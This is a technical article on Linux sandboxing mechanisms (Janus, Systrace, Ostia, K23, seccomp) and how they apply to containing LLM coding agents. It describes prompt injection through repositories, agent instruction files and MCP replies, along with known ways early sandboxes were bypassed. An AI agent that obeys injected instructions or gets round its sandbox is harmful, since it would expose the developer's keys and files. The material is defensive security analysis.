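# Operating-system sandboxes and system-call filters on Linux, and their lessons for LLM agents that run tools

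## What an operating system controls when a program runs

A sandbox limits what a running program can read, change or contact, whatever the program's code tries to do. People use sandboxes to run software that they do not trust. Web browsers sandbox the code that draws web pages, and phones sandbox each app. On Linux, anyone who builds a sandbox has to combine several mechanisms, which developers added for different purposes over more than twenty years. People now also use these mechanisms to contain coding agents, in which a large language model (LLM) writes commands and ordinary software runs them, often on a developer's own laptop and under the developer's own account.

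### One file read, from program to disk

The kernel is the privileged core of the operating system, and only it can access files, devices and the network directly. A process is a running program. MIT's *xv6 book* (2012), the manual for a small teaching system modelled on Unix, describes a process as memory that holds instructions, data and a stack. The processor separates processes from the kernel by running ordinary programs in user mode and the kernel in supervisor mode. Instructions that control devices or rearrange memory work only in supervisor mode. Page tables, which only supervisor-mode code can change, determine which memory each process can access.

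A process that only computes can damage little besides itself. To have an effect outside its own memory, it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Suppose a test program needs to read `package.json`, the file that lists a JavaScript project's dependencies and scripts. The process places a few numbers in the processor's registers: the number of the system call (257 for `openat`, the usual call for opening files on 64-bit Intel and AMD machines), the memory address of the text "package.json", and flags that specify read access. It then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to supervisor mode and makes it jump to an entry point the kernel set in advance, so the program cannot choose where in the kernel execution begins.

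The kernel copies the path out of the process's memory and follows it directory by directory, starting from the process's current directory. On the way it may meet symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another path. When it reaches an actual file, it checks the permissions and, if they allow reading, records the open file in a table that belongs to this process. According to the Linux manual's *open(2)*, the program gets back a file descriptor, a small nonnegative integer that serves as an index into the table. The process then makes a second system call, `read`, with the file descriptor, the address of an empty buffer and a byte count. If the descriptor is 5, the kernel looks up entry 5, fetches the contents from disk unless it already has a copy in memory, and fills the buffer.

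The kernel checks permission when a process opens a file, not when it reads from it. After that, the process refers to the file by a descriptor instead of its name. A sandbox rule about opening files can therefore leave the far more frequent reads and writes alone, as MIT's lecture notes *System call interposition* (2025) point out. A process can also read a file without opening it, if it inherited the descriptor from the process that started it or received it from another process over a local socket.

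Kernel designers assume that user code is actively malicious and that kernel code is trustworthy, according to MIT's *OS design* (2025), so any bug in the kernel may be a security hole.

### Whose permissions the program has

Linux needs sandboxes even though the kernel already treats every program as hostile, because the kernel's file permission check does not consider which program is running, who wrote it or why it is requesting access. Each file carries three groups of three permission bits. According to the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)*, the first group applies when the process's effective user ID, essentially the account under which it acts, equals the ID of the file's owner.

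A private SSH key lets its owner log in to servers and push code. The key file normally sits in `~/.ssh`, with permissions that let only the owner read and write it. These permissions stop other accounts on the same laptop from reading the key, but they don't stop a script in a package the owner just installed, because the script runs under the owner's user ID. Unix permission checks date from time-sharing machines and isolate users from one another. According to MIT's notes, an untrusted process cannot corrupt other users' data, but it can corrupt the data of the user who runs it.

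Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, gave this arrangement the name ambient authority: authority that a program exercises without selecting it. Their example is the Unix call `open()`. The caller presents no credential with the request, and the request simply succeeds or fails. They contrast it with a capability, a reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. A file descriptor comes close to being one, since a process that holds descriptor 5 can use that file and a process without the descriptor gains nothing from knowing the number. (Linux also uses the word "capability" for a fixed list of administrator powers, such as the power to change the owner of any file on the system. That is a different thing.)

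Miller and colleagues explain why Unix-type systems came to assign permissions to user accounts rather than to individual processes. An access list has to name everyone who may have access, and someone has to keep it up to date. That is manageable for user accounts but nearly impossible for processes, which start and exit constantly. A system can still give each program its own account, as Android does for apps. On a laptop, this requires administrator rights, and the program cannot reach the project files it is supposed to work on until someone also changes the files' permissions.

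### The reference monitor and least privilege

The standard account of what makes an access check reliable comes from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, took as the threat a malicious user with a legitimate account who can write and run any program. The proposed defence was a reference monitor, a component that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorised references. Anderson set three requirements:

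- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Without this there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases, or that it always runs.

The last requirement can look like fussiness, given that one can always hire people to attack the system and repair what they find. Anderson had an answer to that. When such a team finds flaws, nobody knows whether others remain, and when it finds none, the security of the system is simply unknown. (No known team had yet come back empty-handed.)

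The study's worked example was the HIS 635, a Honeywell machine running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user program to its own stretch of memory, much as a reference monitor would, but this check did not always run. Programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the check suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not solve the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

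The Linux kernel's source code runs to tens of millions of lines, though any one machine uses only a fraction of them. Anderson's standard requires a reference monitor to be small enough to analyze and test completely, so no sandbox that relies on the Linux kernel for enforcement has a true reference monitor. Sandbox builders accept a weaker guarantee and try to shrink the attack surface, the part of the kernel's code that an untrusted program can reach.

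Even a perfect monitor that validates each reference against what is authorised "for that user", as Anderson's mechanism does, would still let the package's script read the SSH key. Such a monitor does not enforce the principle of least privilege, which in the wording of Miller and colleagues requires every entity to operate with the minimal set of privileges necessary for its task. They stress that this means both access to as few resources as possible and access for as few subjects as possible. Unix accounts lack the second part. A sandbox supplies it by treating one run of one command as a separate subject, with fewer rights than the person who started it.

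### The three parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts Simon Willison's definition of an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". On a developer's laptop, such an agent has three parts. The model chooses the next action. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that sends it the task and the conversation so far, parses the reply, carries out any requested action, appends the result and calls the model again. Tool processes are the operating-system processes that the harness starts for those actions, such as a shell that runs `npm test`.

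An operating-system sandbox can restrict some of these parts much better than others. The model usually runs on a provider's computers, where the laptop's rules do not apply. Even a model on the same machine produces only text, and confining its process does not restrict which tool calls that text can contain. The harness is a normal process, so a sandbox can enclose it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the company's AI red team, recommends enclosing the entire development environment. But the harness needs a connection to the model's provider and a credential for it, so a policy that lets the harness work allows more than `npm test` needs.

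Tool processes are the natural thing to sandbox because the harness can set restrictions before a command starts running, and those restrictions can extend to every process the command starts. However, some tools do not have their own process. A harness may edit a file itself or pass a request to a remote service, and a sandbox around tool processes then has no effect. NVIDIA also warns that hooks (commands that a harness runs automatically at certain events) and the local helper programs that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) often run outside the sandbox.

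The harness can check only the text of a command, which limits the simpler approach of having it inspect each command and refuse the bad ones. For example, `npm test` runs whatever `package.json` lists under the name "test". NVIDIA notes that once a subprocess has started, the application cannot monitor or control it. Written instructions to the model are weaker still. Pirch and colleagues observe that security guidance in an agent's prompt files works only through the model, so later text in the conversation can override it. They studied general-purpose assistants of the OpenClaw type and excluded coding agents as more tightly controlled, but this point applies to any model that reads its instructions and untrusted material in one context.

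### Reasons to distrust a tool process

The most discussed reason is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in content that the agent reads. NVIDIA lists several places where an attacker can plant them, including malicious repositories and pull requests, Git histories, the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session, and replies from MCP servers. In older terms, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program that someone has manipulated into misusing its legitimate authority.

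A model can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. To empty a build directory, it might run `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` in a shell where `BUILD_DIR` has no value. The shell then expands the pattern to everything at the top of the file system, and the command deletes whatever the owner's account can delete.

A hostile package can do harm even when the model has made no mistake. The command `npm install` downloads the packages that a project names and the packages that those depend on, often hundreds in all. A package can include a script that npm runs during installation. Turning these scripts off gives only limited protection, because the tests load the packages' code soon afterwards. Agents have a similar supply chain in skills, which are bundles of instructions that can include programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of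 malicious skills in February 2026.

A sandbox does not have to distinguish between these causes. In each case, a process with the owner's authority makes system calls that the owner would not want, so whoever writes the policy can assume, as the kernel's designers do, that any process inside the sandbox may be hostile.

### The running example

An agent is working in a project directory on a laptop. It runs `npm install` and then the tests. The owner's SSH keys are in the home directory. Good rules for the two commands would look roughly like this:

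| Resource | `npm install` | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| Project directory | read and write | read and write |
| Agent configuration and Git hooks inside the project | no writing | no writing |
| Node.js, npm and system libraries | read and execute | read and execute |
| Temporary files and npm's download cache | private copies | private temporary files only |
| `~/.ssh` and the rest of the home directory | nothing | nothing |
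| The owner's SSH agent | nothing | nothing |
| Network | the package registry only | only servers that the tests themselves start |

Changing some files inside the project can be dangerous. Git runs the scripts in its hooks directory when the owner next commits, outside any sandbox, and a changed agent configuration can run commands or steer later sessions. npm's cache is normally in the home directory, which is why the table lists a private copy. The SSH agent is a background process that holds unlocked keys and signs login requests for other programs, so a hostile script that can connect to it can use those keys without reading the key file.

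NVIDIA ranks these protections differently. It requires limits on network traffic, on writes outside the workspace and on writes to configuration files, but only recommends blocking reads outside the workspace. This makes some sense, since a stolen key is useless to an attacker who cannot send it anywhere. But it still seems too lenient for SSH keys. The install step needs a network connection, and a registry that accepts uploaded packages could receive a key inside one, so it is safer to block reads of the keys as well.

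The table has problems too. Project directories often contain `.env` files with access tokens, which the tests may need. Some projects also fetch a private dependency over SSH, so `npm install` has a legitimate use for a key. NVIDIA's solution is to allow reading one named key file. This works, but every package script in the same sandbox can then also read the key.

Writing such a table is easier than enforcing it, because a system call doesn't use the table's terms. MIT's notes give examples of arguments that can't be judged on their own. Whether a memory address is acceptable depends on what the process has stored there. Whether the file "x" is acceptable depends on the current directory, and the path "a/b/c" depends on what "a" and "a/b" are, since either may be a symbolic link. What descriptor 5 refers to depends on entry 5 of the process's descriptor table. Janus, an early tool that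 intercepted system calls, had to work these things out itself. The later Linux filter seccomp receives the call's number and its raw arguments. A check deeper in the kernel can wait until the path has been resolved to a file. It is therefore useful to ask what information each mechanism has when it allows or blocks a call.

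## Early tools that intercepted system calls, and their flaws

The first version of Janus used an interface that Solaris provides for debuggers, which gave it the number of each system call and let it read the program's memory. From these it had to work out which file or network address the call would reach. Researchers call this kind of check interposition, because it happens between a program's system call and the kernel's execution of it. Nearly all the flaws they later found came from mistakes in working out what a call would do, or from the delay between the tool's decision and the kernel's action.

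### Janus and the browser's helper programs

Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues (1996), in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications*, wrote Janus because malicious files could exploit the helper programs that web browsers relied on. Browsers of the time passed many downloaded files to these programs, chosen by file type. PostScript documents, for instance, went to a viewer that used the Ghostscript interpreter. PostScript is a full programming language, and older versions of Ghostscript let a malicious document start other programs and read or write the user's files. Ghostscript had more than 60,000 lines of C, and the team thought it unrealistic to rewrite every such helper safely.

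They also decided against changing the kernel. A user would need an administrator to install the change, and a bug in it could expose the whole machine. They wanted a tool that any user could run while the normal file permissions still applied.

The C library is an easy place to intercept system calls, since most programs make them through its wrapper functions. *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (Jain and Sekar, 2000) describes earlier tools that replaced the library with a version containing modified wrappers, which was simple and very fast. But Goldberg and colleagues point out that a hostile program can bypass the library and make system calls directly. They also put Janus in a separate process, because a program can change anything in its own memory.

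The kernel therefore had to stop the program and hand control to Janus. Many Unix systems could do this through `ptrace`, a system call that lets one process observe and control another. But `ptrace` stopped the program at every system call or at none, and on many systems the tracing process could not make an individual call fail without killing the program. Solaris 2.4 had a better tracing interface, which let Janus choose which calls stopped the program, read their arguments and abort them individually.

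The user described the policy in a configuration file. The line `path allow read,write /tmp/*` loaded a module that checked file paths and configured it to permit reading and writing under `/tmp`. Janus let a call proceed only if some module explicitly allowed it. In the sample policy, a helper had full access to one scratch directory, could read certain libraries and configuration files, and had no network access except to the display. Access to the display was still risky because any program connected to it could interfere with other programs' windows. The team therefore connected the helper to Xnest, a second display server that draws everything inside a single window.

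Janus had about 2,100 lines of code. To measure how much it slowed programs down, the team played nine short films and displayed seven PostScript files, 50 times each with Janus and 50 times without, and found no significant slowdown. These tests favoured Janus because both programs mostly compute, and the calls they make most often, `read` and `write`, ran at full speed, since Janus checked files only when a program opened them. `npm install` creates thousands of small files, and for each one the system would have had to stop the process, wake Janus and wait for its decision.

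### One open() call in the later Janus

The Linux version of Janus at first used `ptrace`, and its developers eventually replaced that with a kernel module of their own. Garfinkel (2003), in *Traps and Pitfalls*, describes the result, which combined the module with a supervisor, a trusted process outside the sandbox that held the policy. Suppose a test program in the sandbox calls `open("package.json")`:

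1. The program makes the system call and the processor enters the kernel.
2. A hook at the kernel's entry point finds `open` on the list of sensitive calls and passes control to the Janus module.
3. The module copies the path out of the program's memory into a kernel buffer, has the kernel resolve it to a full path such as `/home/ana/project/package.json`, and redirects the call's argument to this copy. It puts the program to sleep and notifies the supervisor.
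4. The supervisor wakes up, fetches the details of the call from the module, compares them with its policy and replies "allow" or "deny".
5. If the answer is "allow", the kernel carries out the call, taking the path from its own buffer. If it is "deny", the program receives an error.

Janus originally resolved paths in the supervisor, but the developers got this wrong and moved the work into the kernel as step 3. Step 5 is still weak because the kernel has to look up the path again to open the file, and the directories may have changed since step 3.

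### Systrace

Niels Provos's Systrace, which OpenBSD and NetBSD shipped, closely resembled the later Janus. It too had a small addition to the kernel and a supervisor that held the policy. Its rules were easier to read, each naming a system call or group of calls, a condition on the arguments and a verdict. A rule for the project directory might look like this:

`native-fsread: filename match "/home/ana/project/*" then permit`

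Here `fsread` stands for the calls that read from the file system. A rule that denied a call could also specify the error code the program received.

Few users could write such a list from scratch, so Systrace could produce a first draft. The user ran the program once in training mode, and Systrace recorded the calls it made as permitted. On later runs, Systrace prompted the user about any call that no rule covered, and the answer could become a new rule. If nobody was there to answer, Systrace denied the call and logged it. The approach depends on a clean training run, because if a package steals a key during training, the resulting rules permit it to do so again.

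The supervisor could also rewrite arguments before the kernel acted on them. It replaced a file name with its fully resolved form so that the kernel would open the name the supervisor had checked. Sysjail, a container tool built on Systrace, rewrote network addresses. When a program asked to accept connections on every address of the machine, Sysjail substituted the container's address.

Systrace added little delay to calls that its policy always permitted or always denied, because it handled them in the kernel. Only calls whose arguments needed checking had to wait for the supervisor.

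### Stale records and forgotten routes

Garfinkel had helped build several versions of Janus, and his paper sorts the mistakes into five classes. One is duplicating information the kernel already holds or work it already does.

His example is a web server that may accept TCP connections on port 80 but may not use UDP on that port. When the server calls `bind` to claim the port, it identifies the socket only by a descriptor number, so Janus had to look up the socket's type. Janus kept its own table of the sockets the program created, but did not update it when the program called `dup2`, which can make an existing number refer to a different socket. The table could then list descriptor 7 as a TCP socket after it had become a UDP socket, and Janus would approve a `bind` that the policy prohibited.

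Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and others had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. The developers then chose to query the kernel for the socket's type whenever they needed it. They could have added `dup2` and similar calls to the list of events that update the table, but they would have had to find every such call and keep looking for new ones.

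Duplicating the kernel's code causes the same trouble. Janus first resolved file paths with its own routine, which overlooked some special cases. For example, the Linux path `/proc/self` refers to whichever process looks it up, so the supervisor and the sandboxed program get different results for it. The developers later had Janus call the kernel's own routine on behalf of the sandboxed process, which let them delete several hundred lines from the supervisor.

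A tool can also guard the obvious calls but leave open other ways to reach the same resource. A process that cannot open any file may still create one by crashing, if the system writes a copy of its memory to disk. If one sandboxed process may read private data, another may use the network, and the two can pass descriptors or data to each other, the private data can leave the machine. Background services are another route. Garfinkel's example is a Linux service that looks up user accounts for other programs and answers through a socket in the file system. A policy that grants access to that socket also grants access to any information the service will return.

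The SSH agent in the running example is another such service, so anyone writing a policy has to list the services a program can contact as well as the files it can open.

### Check-to-use races

A check-to-use race is a flaw in which something changes after it is checked but before the kernel uses it. Security researchers usually call it TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". It can occur whenever one component approves an operation, another carries it out, and something the operation depends on can change in between. In Janus, a supervisor decided whether to allow a call and the kernel acted later, so every checked call left time for such a change.

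How serious the gap is depends on who can change what the call relies on. Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, distinguish state that the threads of one process share, state that several processes share, and state that the whole system shares. (Threads are parts of a program that run at the same time in the same memory.)

In an `open` call, for example, the program passes the kernel only the memory address of the path, and the text stays in the program's memory. After a supervisor reads and approves the path, another thread can overwrite it before the kernel reads it again to carry out the call. Plain numbers do not have this problem, because the program passes them in processor registers, which the kernel saves as the call begins. The later version of Janus fixed the problem for paths and network addresses by copying them into kernel memory once and having both the supervisor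 and the kernel use the copy. The code for this made up about a quarter of the module. Seccomp avoids the problem by never following pointers, so it cannot check paths.

Threads normally also share a current directory and a descriptor table, which copying the path does not protect. If the supervisor approves `open("shadow")` while the current directory is `/tmp`, and another thread then switches to `/etc`, the call opens `/etc/shadow`, the system's password file. Janus's resolved paths do not depend on the current directory, but a descriptor number can still come to refer to something else between check and use. The developers found no simple cure and refused to run programs with several threads. Garfinkel wrote at the time that few Linux applications used threads. Node.js starts several, so this version of Janus could not have run `npm install` or the tests in the running example.

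The file system is the hardest case because every process shares it. Suppose a policy lets a program write to two files in `/tmp` but only read a third. The program asks to write to the first, which is a symbolic link to the second, and the supervisor approves the request because the policy allows writing to both. If another process points the link at the third file before the kernel follows it, the program can write to a file it should only be able to read. Resolving the path first, as Janus and Systrace both did, does not solve this on its own, because any part of the resolved path can be replaced with a symbolic link after the check.

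### Three failed rules about symbolic links

Garfinkel uses symbolic links to illustrate another kind of failure, in which a tool tries to make a complicated interface safe by forbidding part of it. He describes a series of attempts from his own experience.

Janus could stop a program from creating links to restricted files, but this would not cover links that existed before the program started or links that other programs create. Janus could also stop the program from renaming links, so that it couldn't move an existing link to a useful place. However, the program could still rename the directory that contains a link, which changes where the link leads if its target is relative.

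The remaining option was to refuse access through symbolic links. Linux has a flag for `open` that makes the call fail if the path ends in a link, and Janus could add this flag to every call. The flag applies only to the last part of the path, so in `/tmp/foo`, `tmp` may still be a link. Refusing links would also break legitimate software. For example, npm fills `node_modules/.bin` with symbolic links to the command-line tools that a project uses, and a test command usually starts one of them.

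Each rule looked sufficient until someone thought of another operation that affects the same files. Garfinkel concluded that forbidding calls could not solve the problem in general, and that the sandbox had to control how files are opened. He also raised a last class of failure, unrelated to timing.

### When denying a call makes things worse

A sandbox denies a call by returning an error, which the program may not handle. Many Unix services start with administrator rights and then use `setuid` to switch to an ordinary account. If a sandbox denies the `setuid` call and the service does not check the result, it continues with full administrator rights. Garfinkel found this mistake in several common FreeBSD services after a casual look. Programs also failed to check the results of calls that limit their use of memory or remove rights from a descriptor.

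Goldberg and colleagues argued that a user-level sandbox could not reduce security even in the worst case, because the existing access controls remained in place. That was reasonable for a document viewer without special privileges, but it does not hold for programs that give up privileges as they run. Garfinkel advises allowing calls that reduce a program's privileges, and stopping the program entirely if the policy cannot allow `setuid`.

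Even a harmless denial can stop a program from working. Solaris could report an aborted call only as "interrupted", and many programs respond to that error by retrying the call. Some got stuck in a loop, so the first version of Janus killed a program after denying the same call 100 times in a row.

Garfinkel prefers to give the program a private copy of the resource where possible. A program that needs to modify a shared configuration file can then modify its own copy, which avoids an error that its author did not expect. The running example uses a private copy of npm's download cache for the same reason. If the sandbox blocked writes to the cache, `npm install` might fail. With a copy, it works normally and cannot plant anything in the cache that the owner's other projects use.

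### Watson's tests of three tools

To exploit a race condition, an attacker has to change something in the very short time between check and use. Watson (2007), in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, tested whether this was possible in practice in Systrace and two similar tools, GSWTK and CerbNG, and defeated protections in all three. The gap was much longer in Systrace, which consulted a supervisor, than in GSWTK, which ran entirely in the kernel. His attacks succeeded every time on both, so making the check faster does not fix the problem.

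GSWTK came with 23 ready-made checking modules for Unix systems, and 16 of them had at least one such flaw. Some of these flaws let a program bypass an access rule. Others let it falsify the log, so an administrator would see a harmless command instead of the one that ran. Argument rewriting failed too, because a program could change an argument again after the tool had replaced it.

The modules that withstood attack included one that counted system calls, one that looked for suspicious sequences of them, and one that denied all operations that need administrator rights. They relied on the call's number or the kernel's own record of the process's identity, neither of which a program can alter from another thread. A checking tool that uses only such information is much safer, but it can enforce far fewer policies.

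Watson also found flaws in the defences that developers had added. Systrace copied arguments into a reserved area of the program's memory, but the program's other threads could still change them there. CerbNG made the memory pages holding the arguments read-only during the call, but its implementation had errors. Even a correct version could break legitimate programs, because unrelated data on the same page would become read-only too.

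In a diagram, he notes, these tools look just like a reference monitor. They seem to meet Anderson's three requirements, since they run with the kernel's protection, check every relevant call and are small. But they check a copy of the request, and the kernel may act on something different, whereas the monitor in Anderson's study checks the reference that the program actually makes.

Watson describes two ways to fix the problem. The first is for the kernel to receive all of a call's arguments in one message, so that the check and the operation use the same values. This would end races over arguments in memory, but not races over what a name refers to, such as when a symbolic link changes. The second, which Linux Security Modules use, is to place the checks inside the kernel, at a point where the kernel has already found the object and can keep it locked during the check.

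### Ostia: a supervisor that opens the file itself

Garfinkel and colleagues had already found another way to bring the check and the operation together. Their sandbox, Ostia, does not tell the kernel whether to let the program open a file. A supervisor opens the file and hands the program the result. (The paper calls this supervisor an "agent", a term that had nothing to do with language models in 2004.)

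A small kernel module blocks every call that would give the program direct access to a new file or network connection. When the test program calls `open("package.json")`, the module redirects the call to a library that Ostia has loaded into the program's memory. The library sends the request to the supervisor over a local socket. If the policy permits it, the supervisor opens the file itself and sends the file descriptor back over the socket. The program then reads and writes through the descriptor directly, at full speed.

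The library does not have to be trustworthy, even though a hostile program can modify or skip it. The kernel module refuses any call that skips the library, and a modified library can only send the supervisor a different request, which the supervisor checks like any other.

This arrangement eliminates most of the races. The supervisor has its own copy of the request, its own current directory and its own descriptor table, and the program's threads cannot change any of them. Ostia can therefore run multithreaded programs, which Janus could not.

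The file system is still shared, so a changed symbolic link could make a careless supervisor open the wrong file. But the supervisor is a single program that the sandbox developer controls, so the developer can make it open files carefully. Garfinkel had described how to follow a path one directory at a time, examining each symbolic link and checking every step against the policy. A supervisor written today can use `openat2`, a newer Linux call that can refuse symbolic links anywhere in a path.

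Ostia's supervisor, like Janus, keeps its own record of the program's current directory and user account. Janus's record was wrong whenever it differed from the kernel's. Ostia avoids this problem because the supervisor handles the program's requests to change directory or account, and relies on its own record instead of the kernel's for the calls it performs. An error in that record can still make a program behave incorrectly.

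The design also reduced the amount of new kernel code. Ostia's kernel module had about 200 lines of C and took a few days to write, while the version of Janus that the team used for comparison had 1,400 lines and took many weeks. The trusted code outside the kernel was about the same size in both, at roughly 3,000 lines. Less kernel code is safer because a bug in the kernel can give an attacker control of the whole machine, while a bug in the supervisor usually defeats only the sandbox.

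Ostia has drawbacks of its own. The supervisor has to reproduce every part of a file operation that depends on the calling process, including its permissions and the default permissions for new files. Some operations cannot be moved to another process. A program that replaces itself with a new one through `execve` has to make that call itself, so Ostia needed a special version that takes a descriptor instead of a path. A single supervisor for the whole sandbox could also cause a deadlock, because while it waited for data on behalf of one process, it could not serve the process that was supposed to send the data. Ostia therefore starts a separate supervisor for each sandboxed process.

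The supervisor also holds the authority that the sandbox takes away from the program. If its policy check has a bug, it may open the SSH key and give it to the program. Linux now has a general mechanism, seccomp user notification, for passing selected calls to a supervisor, and supervisors that use it pose the same risk.

### K23 and interception inside the process

Stopping a program and switching to another process is slow, so some recent tools have gone back to intercepting system calls within the program's own memory. They replace the machine instruction that makes a system call with a jump to their own code. This is difficult because the system-call instruction on 64-bit Intel and AMD processors is only two bytes long, and an ordinary jump to a distant address takes more space.

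A tool called zpoline solves this by replacing the system-call instruction with another two-byte instruction, which jumps to the address in a register. That register already holds the system call's number. These numbers are all small, so the jump lands near memory address zero, where zpoline has placed code that leads to the checking function. It finds the instructions to replace by scanning the program when it starts. *System Call Interposition Without Compromise* (Jacobs, Gulmez and colleagues, 2024) presents lazypoline, which instead replaces each instruction when the program first uses it to make a system call. To catch these first calls, lazypoline uses Syscall User Dispatch, a Linux feature that interrupts a process with a signal whenever it makes a system call.

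Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025), in *Clair Obscur*, found five kinds of problem in the two tools and built a replacement, K23:

| Problem | How it arises | What K23 does |
|---|---|---|
| A program escapes interception | Both tools load through an environment variable, which a new process may not inherit; a program can also switch off lazypoline's signals | Restores the variable for each new process and stops a program that tries to switch the signals off |
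| The tool misses some calls | Programs make calls before the tool has loaded; zpoline also misses code that appears later | Uses `ptrace` from the first instruction until its own code is ready, and catches later calls with signals |
| The tool changes the wrong bytes | Data, or part of a longer instruction, can look like a system call | Changes only the places that it recorded in an earlier trusted run |
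| Some program errors no longer cause a crash | A jump to address zero normally ends the program, but in lazypoline it reaches the tool's code; zpoline checks for this at a cost in memory | Checks each jump against a short list of known places |
| Threads run half-changed code | lazypoline changes instructions while other threads may be running them | Makes all its changes once, at the start |

Some of these problems occur without an attacker. The team discovered the first when one of their test programs started another program with an empty environment, which switched off the interception. The second is also common, since even `ls` makes more than 100 system calls before the tool's library has loaded.

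K23 needs a preparatory run with harmless input to record where the program makes system calls. The list is short, with 10 places for `ls` and 92 for the database server Redis. It does not have to be complete, because K23 still intercepts calls from places it missed, only more slowly.

In a test that made the same trivial system call 100 million times, interception through signals alone took about 15 times as long as no interception. K23 took 1.28 to 1.39 times as long, depending on which safety checks were on, while lazypoline took 1.38 times as long and zpoline 1.13 to 1.16 times. With web servers and databases, K23 kept about 98 percent of normal performance on average, and signals alone kept 57 percent. These tests measured only the time added by interception, because the checking function just passed each call on. A sandbox that compares every path with a policy would be slower.

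K23 catches system calls better, but it is not a complete sandbox for a hostile package. Its code and data are in the same memory as the program's, and Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume that some other mechanism prevents the program from altering K23's internal data. The same difficulty led the Janus team to use a separate process in 1996. Catching every call does not remove check-to-use races either. If K23's checking function approves a path and then passes the original call to the kernel, another thread can change the path in between. To prevent this, the function would need a protected copy of the path or a supervisor that opens the file.

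## Seccomp: filtering system calls in the Linux kernel

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", filters a process's system calls inside the Linux kernel. It needs no supervisor and does not modify the program's instructions, so it avoids both the slow switching between processes in Janus and the missed calls that K23 was designed to catch. But a seccomp filter has much less information, because it receives only the values in the processor's registers and cannot look up what they refer to.

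### Strict mode

Andrea Arcangeli wrote the first version of seccomp in 2005 for public grid computing, in which people let strangers run calculations on their computers. Once a process switched on what is now called strict mode, it could make only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `exit` and `sigreturn`, which a program uses to resume after handling a signal. The kernel killed the process if it tried any other call.

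A process can run untrusted calculations in seccomp's strict mode if it opens its input and output and reserves all the memory it will need before entering the mode. The Linux manual page *seccomp(2)* recommends strict mode for number-crunching programs that execute untrusted byte code from a pipe or socket.

Few other programs work this way. In strict mode a process cannot open a file, obtain more memory or start a thread. It cannot even exit normally, because the C library's exit function calls `exit_group`, which strict mode does not allow. In 2009 Linus Torvalds doubted that anyone used seccomp. When Google's engineers tried to build a sandbox for the Chrome browser on it, they had to add a trusted thread that made other system calls for the restricted one. Node.js, which runs both npm and the tests in the running example, could not start in strict mode.

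### What a filter receives

Linux 3.5, released in 2012, added filter mode, in which a process supplies its own rules as a small program. Filters use the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which developers had created to select network packets. Each time the process makes a system call, the kernel runs the filter before it starts the call's own code. The filter's entire input is a 64-byte record with four kinds of information:

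- the number of the system call
- a code for the architecture, which shows which set of call numbers applies
- the address of the instruction that made the call
- the six argument values, as they stood in the registers

A filter can load a four-byte piece of this record, do simple arithmetic on it, compare it with a constant, jump forward and return a verdict. It can't jump backward, so it always finishes. As Jia, Zhu and colleagues explain in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023), it also can't store anything for the next call or use other kernel functions. So it can't count calls or check the time. The kernel rejects any filter with more than 4,096 instructions.

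The verdict is a 32-bit number. Its upper half selects one of eight actions, and its lower half can carry extra data, such as an error code for the program. The actions are listed below from highest to lowest precedence.

| Action | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call, which can leave the rest of the process in a broken state |
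| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle itself |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns an error code that the filter chose |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Passes the call to a supervisor outside the sandbox |
| `TRACE` | Passes the call to a debugger, which may change or skip it |
| `LOG` | Records the call and executes it |
| `ALLOW` | Executes the call |

The kernel treats an action that it does not recognise as an instruction to kill.

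### Stacked filters and inheritance

A process can install several filters. The kernel runs all of them on every call, newest first, and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. If one filter allows `openat` and another returns an error for it, the program gets the error. If one filter passes `connect` to a supervisor and another denies it, the supervisor never receives the request. An additional filter can therefore forbid more calls, but it can't permit a call that an earlier filter denied.

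Nobody can remove a seccomp filter from a running process. If the filter allows the process to create child processes, they inherit it, and it stays in force when a process replaces itself with a new program through `execve`. *System Programming for Linux Containers* (Kerrisk, 2023) describes a filter as a declaration that one does not trust the code that runs afterwards.

In the running example, the harness would create a child process, which would install the filter and then execute `npm install`. The shells, Node.js processes and package scripts that npm starts all inherit the filter. The harness remains unrestricted and can still contact the model's provider. The order matters because a filter normally applies only to the thread that installs it. A newly created child has one thread, so the filter covers the whole process. A program that already has several threads must have the kernel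 apply the filter to all of them.

### The no-new-privileges flag

An ordinary user may install a filter only after setting a flag called `no_new_privs`. Without this requirement, users could use filters to attack programs that run with more rights than they have.

Some programs, such as `sudo`, have a "set-user-ID" mark on their file and run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. If a user could install a filter and then start such a program, the filter could intercept `setuid`, the call the program uses to give up those rights, and return error code 0, which means success. The program would keep running as administrator even if it checked the result of `setuid`, because that result would falsely indicate success.

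With the flag set, `execve` ignores the set-user-ID mark, so a new program never has more rights than the one that started it. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. A process without the flag can install a filter only if it holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, a Linux administrator privilege. The flag stops `sudo` from working inside an agent's sandbox, but neither `npm install` nor the tests should need it.

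### A filter that refuses internet sockets

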